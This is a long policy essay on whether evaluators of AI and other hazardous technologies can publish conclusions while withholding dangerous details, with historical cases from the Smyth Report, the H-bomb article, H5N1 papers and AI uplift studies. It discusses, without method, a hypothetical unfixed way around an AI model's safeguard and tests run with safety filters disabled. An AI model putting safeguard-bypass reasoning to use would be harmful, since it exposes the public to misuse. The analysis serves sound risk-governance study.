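Some of METR's argument is still public. In the study of Anthropic's research, METR explained that employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, and that it gave these answers very little weight. Readers can see that this was sensible, which gives them some reason to think METR treated the secret evidence with similar care.

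The agreement of other experts helps only if they formed their opinions independently. Suppose a reader thinks the models are as likely as not to have crossed the threshold, and an evaluator gets such questions right 80% of the time. If the evaluator reports that they crossed it, the reader should be 80% confident that they did. If a second evaluator, equally good and working independently, reports the same, the reader's confidence should rise to about 94%. But if the second evaluator only repeats the first, it should stay at 80%.

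Most people who discussed METR's work in November could only repeat or interpret it. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post about AI systems speeding up the development of better ones, reports that METR's study persuaded many people to expect faster progress. Their agreement adds nothing to METR's own evidence. McCandlish had seen the secret data and said many of METR's conclusions about the speed of research matched his own, but he has a stake in the company. The public needs a second outside evaluator who has access to the data and can publish without the company's approval. Otherwise, the public may hear from that evaluator only when she agrees with the company.

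The public can still check most of an evaluator's credentials when the evidence she reviews is secret. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes founded the organisation in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind. Her background is good evidence that she understands AI companies, but it can't show whether METR read a particular set of redacted data correctly. People with such experience are also scarce, and METR has struggled to hire enough of them despite having plenty of money. If evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group, the experience that best qualifies an evaluator may also be a reason to question her independence.

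Evaluators' interests are easier to check, provided that they disclose them. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies have given it access to their models and credits to use them. Charnock and colleagues also propose that evaluators disclose personal and professional ties and wait before joining a company they have assessed. They suggest rotating staff to keep evaluators from growing too close to the company, but each new evaluator would then have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

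A layperson can also use an evaluator's interests to decide which of its findings to believe. METR needs companies to keep inviting it, and has admitted that this makes it more tactful. A reader should therefore allow for some politeness in its report that Anthropic's risks were low, and give more credence to its suggestion that Anthropic had crossed a warning threshold without recognising it, since METR had a reason to keep quiet about that. But METR exists to study catastrophic risks, and its donors may take more interest in alarming results than in dull ones. Its criticism of Anthropic therefore needs some discounting too, though it probably still deserves more weight than its reassurance.

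Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. Only an expert can predict the next eclipse, but anyone can check the prediction by looking up on the day. Evaluators of secret evidence seldom face such a test. If METR calls a model's risks low and no disaster follows, it may have been right, or it may have been lucky, as the official who approves a dangerous model can be.

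Evaluators could make more of their work checkable by posting a digital fingerprint of each full report before releasing it, as Anthropic already does with software flaws. Once the secret details were no longer sensitive, the evaluator would release the text, and other experts could judge whether the evidence had supported the published conclusion. The company being evaluated would have to agree to the release beforehand.

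Outsiders can check predictions sooner. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled. This was higher than Anthropic's own published figure of 1.7 because METR included scores from models that Anthropic had not yet released. If Anthropic releases those models, outsiders can test them and see whether the scores support METR's estimate.

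## Does judging a risk require the dangerous details?

An evaluator who publishes conclusions without methods helps the public only if people can judge a risk without knowing the method. Most parts of a safety decision don't depend on the dangerous part of the evidence, though the guardians doubt that people can judge a risk without it.

### Five parts of a decision

Song and colleagues say risk assessment aims to find out how severe and how likely a possible harm is, and whether it crosses a threshold that demands action. Someone has to choose that threshold. Assessors also need to consider what it would take to reduce the risk and how sure the testers are, because an uncertain estimate calls for a wider safety margin. The table applies these five parts to the invented case, in which the developer knows of an unfixed way around its safeguard.

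| Part of the decision | What a citizen needs | Does she need to know how the way round works? |
|---|---|---|
| How large the harm is | What one successful attempt would do | No |
| How likely it is | The 200 attempts; the 5%, the 15% and the 90%; the share of novices likely to find the weakness | No, if she trusts whoever estimated the share |
| How sure the testers are | How many people and attacks they tested, how long they had, and how far out they could be | Sometimes, because only the attacks themselves show whether the test was hard enough |
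| What the remedy costs | Three months' delay, and what users lose by it | Not for the cost, but sometimes to judge whether the remedy will work |
| What risk is acceptable | The other four answers and her own values | No |

The experts who make the estimates need more than this, because they have to know what the weakness is before they can sensibly say that 10% of novices will find it. But citizens can take an estimate on trust, as Hardwig's layman does. Technical knowledge gives nobody special authority on the last row, as Robert Dahl argued.

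The guardians' argument is strongest for the entries marked "sometimes" in the table. Past decisions make it easier to see how much that matters in practice.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US War Department published an official account by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth of how American scientists had developed the atomic bomb. In his preface, reproduced in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Smyth Report*, he wrote that citizens are ultimately responsible for their nation's policy and can carry out that responsibility wisely only if they are informed. He didn't expect the average citizen to understand how a bomb works, so he wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain it to everyone else. Citizens would still depend on experts, but they could turn to any expert who had read the report, not only those with security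 clearance.

Officials who cared more about secrecy also wanted a report. Wellerstein (2017) explains in *The Smyth Report* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, feared secrets would escape in many small leaks if the people who had worked on the bomb didn't know what they could talk about. In his foreword, Groves told them that they could discuss whatever the report contained, and that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

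Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, drew up a rule for what the report could include. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, gives it in full. It has three groups of tests:

1. **Value.** The information is important to a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or it is of true scientific interest and likely to help scientists in the United States.
2. **What others know.** Competent scientists already know it, or they could work it out from what they know and the fact that the project succeeded.
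3. **Use to a rival.** It has no real bearing on making atomic bombs, or a group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

Quist says that information had to pass at least one test in each group. But the text he quotes joins the last two groups with "or", so read literally, it required information to pass at least one test in the first group and one in either of the others. On both readings, the report left out how to construct a bomb.

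The rule is sensible, and parts of it would suit AI. Reviewers first consider what readers need, which a rule listing only grounds for secrecy would not require. They then estimate how much a publication would add to what a rival could find out anyway, an early form of the marginal-risk argument. The rule defines "anyway" with a number, so two reviewers who disagree at least know what they disagree about. A committee could similarly ask whether a few competent users would find a model's weakness within a month.

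Smyth first wrote a nearly complete history, then cut much of it to comply with the rule. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how he removed the metallurgy, much of the chemistry and all the work on designing the weapon, but kept the basic nuclear physics. Hanford, the site that made plutonium, had used a fifth of the project's resources but got two paragraphs. Wellerstein thinks the report left out more than it revealed, and that it has misled people ever since about who built the bomb, because it mentions physicists on every page but hardly mentions chemists.

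That is a real distortion, but it probably did little harm to decisions about atomic policy. Smyth's 1962 look back at his report, *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, gives two examples of secrets he had left out: a component used to enrich uranium and a physical effect that nearly stopped the Hanford plant from working. Both were enormously valuable to anyone building a bomb but mattered little for understanding what the project had achieved and what it might lead to. He found it hard to see how Americans could have held their first big argument about atomic energy, over whether civilians should control it, with less information than they had. Smyth was judging his own work, but the choice between civilian and military control did depend on the bomb's power and cost and on who could be trusted with it, and people could consider those questions without the technical details of how to build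 one.

In *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, the physicist von Hippel argues that the report was accurate and made clear where the secrets began. Readers who wanted to know how the bomb fitted together knew that the answer was secret.

### When the question is whether a remedy will work

A few months later the same government faced a case from one of the "sometimes" rows. In March 1946 five consultants to the State Department, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed putting the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority. They wrote in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that security had kept them from including all the facts they had considered, but that the published facts were enough for a "useful appraisal" of their conclusions. The Secretary of State released the report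 so that the public could debate it.

The committee of officials that forwarded the report was less comfortable. It expected other governments and their legislatures to need more information before they could tell whether the plan was workable. It also estimated that this information might save as much as a year for a rival that could otherwise build a bomb within five years.

So the government had already published enough for people to decide whether they wanted international control, but not enough for them to judge whether this version would work. Inspectors looking for a secret bomb factory must know what such a factory needs, and that knowledge would also help someone build one. A similar problem arises when a developer says it has repaired a safeguard. Anyone can weigh the delay, but only someone who knows the attack can tell whether the repair stops it.

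The consultants also said that they had started with very different views and had become unanimous after weeks of unlimited access to the facts. They believed others would have a similar experience if they could study the facts as closely, and suggested that "only then, perhaps" could anyone weigh the wisdom of their judgement. This is hard to reconcile with their confidence in the published facts. They may simply have grown attached to their own plan, but their account is the best evidence in this history for the guardians' view.

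### Fallout

In 1945, Americans most lacked information about what radiation does to people, which would not have helped anyone build a bomb. Wellerstein finds that the project's leaders had not expected radiation sickness to be a serious problem, because they thought blast and fire would kill anyone close enough to suffer from it. When reports of it came from Japan, Groves and others tried to deny or play them down, fearing sympathy for the Japanese and revulsion at the bomb. JSTOR Daily's *Hiding the Radiation of the Atomic Bombs* summarises research by the historian Janet Farrell Brodie on how officials worked to limit what the public understood. These officials were withholding the size of the harm, which citizens need to know first when judging a risk.

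During the 1950s, public concern moved to fallout, the radioactive dust from weapons tests. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. People wanted to know how much radioactive material was reaching their milk and their children's bones, and how many people would fall ill. Scientists could measure the amount of radioactive material without access to secrets. From 1958, researchers in St Louis collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth and tested them for strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium. They found more of it in the teeth of children born after the large tests began.

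Scientists found it harder to say how many people such doses would harm. The chemist Linus Pauling and the physicist Edward Teller argued about it on television in 1958. Scientists disagreed mainly because they knew little about the effects of low doses, not because anyone was hiding the answer. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Fallout was only one of their reasons, and nobody can say how much the evidence from the teeth contributed. But the public had argued for years about whether the tests were worth the harm, while the weapons' design stayed secret.

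The health data and the design weren't entirely separate, however, because measurements of the fallout could reveal how the bomb worked. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, studied Japanese measurements of the ash that fell on the fishing boat. From these he worked out roughly how the bomb had produced its energy, which led him to conclude that it had released far more radioactive material than official statements suggested.

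AI developers could face the same difficulty. Suppose a company publishes a model's success rates on 20 dangerous tasks, and one rate is five times as high as the rest. An attacker would then know which task to try, even though the company revealed no method. Publishing one combined figure for all 20 tasks would avoid this, but it would also hide from the public which danger is the worst.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

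In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that a dangerous new microbe might escape. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and set up a board to study them. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the board had nine members, none of them a research scientist.

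The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (reproduced in City of Cambridge (1976)). He decided against a panel of biologists because, he wrote, the city had a problem only because scientists disagreed about the hazard, and it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, since the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. The members he chose were outsiders to genetics but not a random sample of the city. They included a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, the secretary to a hospital's board and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. *One city's concern*, a 1977 newspaper report, also lists a professor of urban planning.

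After roughly 100 hours of hearings and study, the board concluded that the research could go ahead in laboratories with the second-highest of four levels of containment, under federal guidelines and some extra conditions. The council made the board's recommendations law in February 1977, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The city's rules went further than the federal ones. For example, the National Library of Medicine notes that the committees overseeing the research had to include representatives of laboratory technicians, who would be among the first to suffer from an accident. Erik Dahl's *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (1977) reports that by December 1977 a second citizens' group was overseeing the work and taking advice from members of the first.

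The Harvard Crimson asked two Harvard biologists what they thought of the board. Matthew Meselson, who favoured the research, and George Wald, who opposed it, were both impressed. Wald said the board had done a highly successful job of educating itself and had shown sober judgement. His praise is better evidence of a fair process than Meselson's because he had just lost.

Sullivan's reasoning is also relevant to secret evidence. If experts already agree, a citizen loses little by taking their word. But if they disagree, choosing which experts get clearance to see the evidence may decide the conclusion in advance.

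But nothing in Cambridge was secret. Board members could hire consultants, request laboratory plans and ask anyone any follow-up question. Their success shows only that laypeople can judge a technical risk when they have the details. Still, most of the details in Sullivan's instructions were about containment, monitoring, and accidents such as fires. The board needed to know how well a laboratory would contain a microbe, and it could have learned that without instructions for making a dangerous one.

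### Gain-of-function research

Forty years later, American officials combined an open debate with a closed review. Gain-of-function research changes a virus in ways that may help it spread or make it more harmful, usually to learn what natural viruses might do. In October 2014, after a dispute over whether to publish such work on H5N1 bird flu, the government paused funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. A federal advisory board led a review, the National Academies held two public meetings, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a study of more than 1,000 pages on the risks and benefits.

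Gryphon mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones instead of estimating the absolute chance of a pandemic, partly because the data on human error in laboratories were so poor. Readers could learn which kinds of changes would add most to the danger, and how uncertain the estimates were, without learning how to make those changes.

The public part of the process dealt with general rules. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and began sending individual proposals to a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services. The panel met in private, and the department did not publish the panel's reviews or the names of its members. In early 2019 *Science* magazine reported that the panel had approved two flu projects without a public announcement. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, protested in *The Washington Post* that the public could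 not tell who had weighed the risks or how. The department explained that the reviews contained proprietary information and details of competing grant applications.

Neither of these is an information hazard. The reviews may well have contained hazardous passages, but nobody could have learned how to alter a virus from the panel's estimate of the risk, its reasons for accepting that risk or the names of its members. Officials had held an open debate about what risk was acceptable in general, but then hid the answer to every later question about a particular project, including questions a citizen could have judged.

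The rules have since changed. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

### AI results without methods

The best example of a published estimate of how much AI adds to a risk comes from an experiment in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks represented the work of making a virus, but they used harmless materials and did not form a complete project. A randomly chosen half of the participants could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous requests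 switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence. A citizen can compare those figures without knowing what any of the nine who succeeded did in the lab.

She also needs to know how far to trust them, and that can be published just as safely. There were so few successes that the results were compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it was or multiplying it by 2.6, from 6.6% to about 17%. If the models had tripled the odds of success, the experiment would have had only a 73% chance of detecting it. The invented case assumes a slightly larger effect than that, so even a model as dangerous as the invented one could have appeared harmless in such a test.

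Other results suggest that the AI models helped slightly. The group with the models did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further before failing. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though they may have had no effect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

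Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected a quite different result. In a survey, they predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. If someone had asked them for a confidential opinion and published only the conclusion, the public would have heard that the models more than doubled the danger. In this case, a public measurement was a better guide than the judgement of people who knew the details.

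The experiment has limits as a model for publication. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing and approved it. But the findings were fairly reassuring, and nobody knows whether the board would have approved publishing a result of 27% against 12%. One board member represented the Frontier Model Forum, which had helped to pay for the work. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. They add that specialists have not agreed on how much help would count as meaningful. More laboratory data can't settle that question, because it is about acceptable risk.

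The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports its hacking results in a similar form. It builds simulated computer networks, sets a model to attack them, and publishes how often the model completes the attack and how far it gets when it fails. The figures describe what the model achieved and leave out the commands it used. Readers also need the number of attempts, because a model that completes 2 out of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. They also need to know whether anyone was defending the simulated network, which testers can disclose without helping an attacker.

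Testers can also safely disclose their own working conditions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that outside testers with little time or access may miss a dangerous capability, or overestimate one because they couldn't repeat their tests. They propose three standard levels of access, from typing questions into a model and reading its answers up to examining and retraining its inner workings. They note that the Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A finding of "nothing dangerous" means much less from testers who had four days and could only question the model than from testers who had two months and full access.

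This removes much of the need for dangerous details in judging how sure the testers are. A citizen can't inspect the attacks that testers tried on a safeguard, but she can learn how many skilled people tried to break it, how many hours they spent, and whether they were still finding new weaknesses when they stopped.

### When experts disagree about the detail

All of this works best when the experts who know the details agree on what they imply. If they don't, a summary may hide the disagreement. In 2014 Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a year of gain-of-function flu research in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who did such research, put the risk from his own laboratory at less than once in 33 billion years. An official summary that called the risk "low" would have concealed that these estimates differ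 by a factor of at least three million.

The two sides were arguing about precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from accident records at other high-security laboratories, while Fouchier made large allowances for the extra measures at his own, such as vaccinating the staff. They were able to argue about this in public because knowing how a laboratory protects its staff doesn't help anyone alter a virus.

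The risk from an AI weakness is harder to judge without the dangerous details, because those can be the details in dispute. Suppose two reviewers have seen a way around the developer's safeguard. One thinks it takes real skill to find and expects 10% of novices to find it, while the other thinks it is fairly obvious and expects 40%. The model would add 3.8 successes a year by the first estimate and 9.2 by the second. A summary that reports the average, 6.5, gives the public a figure that neither reviewer believes.

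Publishing both estimates is better, and sometimes it is enough. If the public will accept up to ten extra successes a year, it can approve the release whichever reviewer is right, and if it will accept no more than three, it can refuse either way. The public needs to know which reviewer is right only if its limit falls between the two estimates, as a limit of five would.

The developer could then settle the disagreement by asking 50 novices to try, under supervision, to get past the safeguard with harmless requests. About 5 would succeed if the first reviewer is right and about 20 if the second is, so a trial of this size would seldom leave much doubt. The developer could publish the count without revealing the method. But the successful novices would know the method, so such a trial suits only a weakness that the developer can soon repair.

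Even that isn't an option in biology, because nobody can responsibly let novices attempt the real task. Researchers have to use stand-ins, as Hong and colleagues did, and experts can disagree about how closely the stand-ins resemble the real task. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some of the steps. A critic who thinks the real task is much easier or much harder than their results suggest can prove it only by describing that task, which she can't safely do in public. A citizen who hears only that experts disagree about how realistic the test was has no good way to choose between them.

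## Does publication make an attack more likely?

In the invented case, the estimated harm from publishing the way around the safeguard depends on a guess that half the novices would use it. Guardians expect attackers to learn readily from what others publish. Supporters of openness think most attackers either already know what is published or can't use it. Attacks with nuclear or biological weapons are too rare to settle the dispute by counting them, so the evidence comes mainly from arguments over particular publications. There is also one document in which a would-be attacker explained where he got the idea.

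### The hydrogen bomb article

American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. The rule began in the Manhattan Project, where all atomic-energy information was "born classified". According to Quist, officials gave little thought to principles until around the end of the war, when they had to decide what to release. Congress put the rule into law in 1946. It applies even to a private citizen who works something out from library books, so he can break the law by publishing his own conclusions.

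In 1979 the government tried to use the rule to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who opposed nuclear weapons, had written it using public sources. Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 28 March in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979).

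The Secretaries of State and Defense told the court that the article would help more countries get hydrogen bombs. The government filed some of its evidence in secret, and defence lawyers with clearance could read it but couldn't discuss it with Morland or his editors. Judge Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he didn't think it was a set of instructions. He also thought that if he wrongly allowed publication, nobody could undo the harm.

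Over the next few months the government's case collapsed. A researcher for the defence found similar information in government reports on a library's open shelves, and officials said they had declassified those reports by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. Morland's article appeared in November. Independent experts argued that it contained no secret, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*. No higher court ruled on the injunction, and Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, considers Warren's opinion still a precedent.

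Nobody has shown that any country used Morland's article to build a bomb, though a country that had would probably keep it secret. Better evidence that the article made little difference is that more than one amateur reached similar conclusions without access to secrets. A government with a team of physicists could presumably have done the same. The amateurs had no confirmation that they were right, but the lawsuit came close to providing it, because officials would probably not have gone to court to suppress ideas that were wrong.

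Morland told the court that if his information wasn't already public, it should be. By the standard of the Smyth Report he was wrong, because citizens can form a view on nuclear weapons without knowing how one works. But if officials claim authority because they hold a secret, citizens need to know whether it is still secret, and Morland's article was good evidence that much of it no longer was.

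The government had already tested how far it could rely on secrecy about weapon design. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. They finished in 1967, and the laboratory's specialists apparently judged the design credible. The result implies that keeping designs secret won't stop a country with a few good physicists from designing a weapon, and that controls on materials matter more.

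Publication may still have made a difference. The three physicists relied on an open literature that had been growing since the Smyth Report. With less to read, they might have taken much longer or failed, but nobody ran the experiment without that literature to find out.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed more than half the people with confirmed infections, though the true death rate may be lower because mild cases go uncounted. It rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

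The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose members had security clearance, what to do. In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals publish the general finding that H5N1 might start a pandemic, but cut the details that would help someone misuse it, as Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths*. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that the board had no legal power over the papers. The journals agreed in principle to the cuts, but *Science* first wanted a written plan from the government for giving the full details to scientists who needed them.

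The government had no such plan. Under a 1985 directive, it could leave basic research open or classify it, with "nothing in between" (*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*). In February 2012, the World Health Organization gathered 22 experts, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and editors from both journals. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that they all thought it impossible to set up a system for sharing the details quickly. Most preferred to publish everything after a delay, during which scientists would explain the work to the public.

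Two participants disagreed about publishing in full: Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the government institute that had funded the research. Keim wanted the redacted papers published quickly because he thought they could persuade policymakers to strengthen defences against flu, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity panel chief voices mixed reaction to WHO meeting*. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman objected to the plan for the public because he feared that the experts would try to educate people out of their worries. He thought that how much safety is enough was "a values question for society".

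The NSABB met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers, unpublished data about the virus in the wild and a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons:

| Question about Fouchier's paper | The majority of 12 | The minority of 6 |
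|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse it? | It did not appear to make misuse possible in the near term | It was "immediately and directly enabling" |
| Would it help to detect a dangerous natural virus? | It might, because health officials would know which changes to look for | Probably not soon, because natural viruses may change in other ways and monitoring was too slow |
| What would secrecy cost? | Other countries might stop sharing information about flu | Cooperation mattered, but the benefits of publishing were unlikely to arrive in full soon |

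Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp more bluntly that they "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international channel for sharing the details and no agency would take on the job. The journals published both papers in full in May and June.

The vote does not strongly support either guardians or supporters of openness. Eighteen people with clearance read the same paper and heard the same briefing, yet they disagreed about whether the paper would help an attacker, which is the sort of question guardians trust cleared experts to answer. The board approved both papers but said they still raised concerns about misuse, and if Berns is right, it approved them partly because nobody had built a secure way to share sensitive results. The board asked the government to create one soon, which *Science* and *Nature* could not have done themselves. *A national framework for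 managing dual-use research of concern*, a much later proposal, still recommends building secure platforms that give vetted researchers access to such data.

No known attack has used either paper in the 14 years since, which is reassuring but proves little. Even if publication had added two percentage points to the chance of such an attack each year, an alarming increase for an event that could start a pandemic, there would be about a 75% chance of seeing no attack in 14 years (0.98^14).

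### What al-Qaeda learned from its enemies

Nobody knows whether any attacker read the H5N1 papers, but there is direct evidence of how al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons. In 2001 journalists obtained a computer that the group had used in Kabul. It held a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, to its military chief. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* quotes him as writing that the group became aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make. The group started a programme the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

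This is the clearest evidence of an attention hazard in the history of these weapons. Al-Zawahiri credited general warnings that officials and commentators had issued to protect people, not a leaked method. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) discusses his message alongside an older example. When governments publicly renounced biological warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan concluded that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them.

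The message also has limits as evidence. It is one man's account of his own thinking, written to recommend a project to a colleague. Al-Qaeda might have had the idea anyway, since a nerve-gas attack in Tokyo by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had already made headlines in 1995. Al-Qaeda also never carried out a biological attack. The warnings gave it a motive but not the ability, and may have led it to waste its time, since they apparently made the weapons sound easier to produce than they were.

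Al-Zawahiri seems to have been attracted by the claim that the weapons were easy to make. A government can tell the public that a danger exists, and what it is doing about it, without publicizing how little effort an attack would take. This is harder for AI developers, because the important finding is often that a model makes something easier. They could still report that the success rate rose from 5% to 15%, and that 85% of people still fail, without issuing a press release claiming that anyone can now do it.

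Silence would also have had drawbacks. The same warnings helped persuade governments to fund vaccines and detection, and few would argue that the Geneva Protocol should have been kept secret.

### Who gains most from a publication

Lewis and colleagues propose that scientists try to predict dangerous results before they do the work, when they have more choices than a journal editor with a finished manuscript. Under this proposal, scientists would then ask how much a result would help good and bad actors, and release it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

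As in the marginal-risk argument, they judge a result by what it adds to what is already widely available. A dangerous project usually needs several pieces of knowledge, and they consider the hardest piece to discover the most hazardous to publish. That piece may be a practical skill instead of an experimental result. A piece is less dangerous while many others are missing, but it can become more dangerous later, for instance when a technique it depends on gets cheaper. They usually advise caution when nobody can tell how hazardous a result is, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one.

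The risk also depends on who the attackers are. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated states, scientists can share an easily discovered fact widely, since those states probably know it or soon will. If the attackers are numerous and unskilled, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery, and publishing it removes that obstacle. In the invented case, the attackers are numerous and unskilled, so a way around the safeguard that is trivial for an expert to find could still be too hard for 90% of them to find on their own.

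Lewis and colleagues also give an example of secrecy that backfired. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence until someone had developed a treatment, which limited who could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories received samples, they found that the toxin was less new than it had seemed and that existing antitoxins did neutralise it. Earlier sharing would probably have corrected the mistake sooner.

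They also warn against trying to impose secrecy late, because attackers can learn from a public dispute over publication which methods experts fear most. *The Progressive*'s article and the H5N1 papers both became famous through such disputes.

They suggest that specialist jargon and unwritten laboratory know-how prevent people from misusing many published results. But an AI model can explain jargon to anyone who asks, so papers that were harmless in novices' hands in 2018 may be less so now. The experiment by Hong and colleagues gives less reason to think that AI models, at least those of mid-2025, can also make up for a lack of laboratory know-how.

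In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe apply similar reasoning to AI research. They argue that a publication helps attackers only if they would not otherwise have had the knowledge and are able to use it. It therefore gives the most help to attackers of middling ability, who can apply a discovery but couldn't have made it. More capable attackers, such as a national laboratory, may not need the paper. Publishing working code or a finished tool helps less skilled attackers too.

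Defenders gain on the same two conditions, but how much they gain also depends on whether someone works on a solution, whether an effective one is possible, and whether people adopt it. Coordinated disclosure works as well as it does because a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and apartment buildings, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

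The table applies these conditions to several cases. The entries for the H-bomb article and the H5N1 papers follow from the disputes over them.

| Publication | Would attackers have had it anyway? | Could they use it? | What could defenders do with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Often | Often | Usually repair it within weeks |
| Morland's article | A capable state, probably | Only a state | Almost nothing |
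| Fouchier's H5N1 paper | Unclear | The board disagreed | Look for similar changes in nature, though the board disagreed about how much that would help |
| A model that writes convincing fake news | Some states | Many people | Try to detect the fakes, and learn to trust text less |
| The way round the invented safeguard | 10% of the novices | Perhaps half | Repair it in three months |

Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher deciding whether to publish should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. They reject the popular excuse that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing, since if everyone reasoned that way, everyone would publish. Their question also addresses the case in which ten companies each release a model only slightly more dangerous than the last.

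"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Its main reason is that AI often exploits human habits instead of faulty code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. No patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and they wouldn't want to lose that trust. A program that detects fake voices might have to listen to everybody's calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices.

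This conclusion dates from when the main worry was fake text and speech. It fits biological misuse better than models like Claude Mythos Preview, which find software flaws that defenders can repair. As Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge, the framework also considers only the security benefits of openness. It leaves out others, such as allowing outsiders to hold laboratories to account. Even if a publication would clearly help attackers more than defenders, that wouldn't settle whether a democracy should allow it.

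### GPT-2: a delay that proved little

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published smaller versions but held back the largest because it feared people would use that model to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

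Critics of OpenAI's delay also borrowed arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that withholding it was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and argued that defenders needed it to study the threat. The team first gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email, then released it to everyone several months later. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous and that the danger was a reason to publish.

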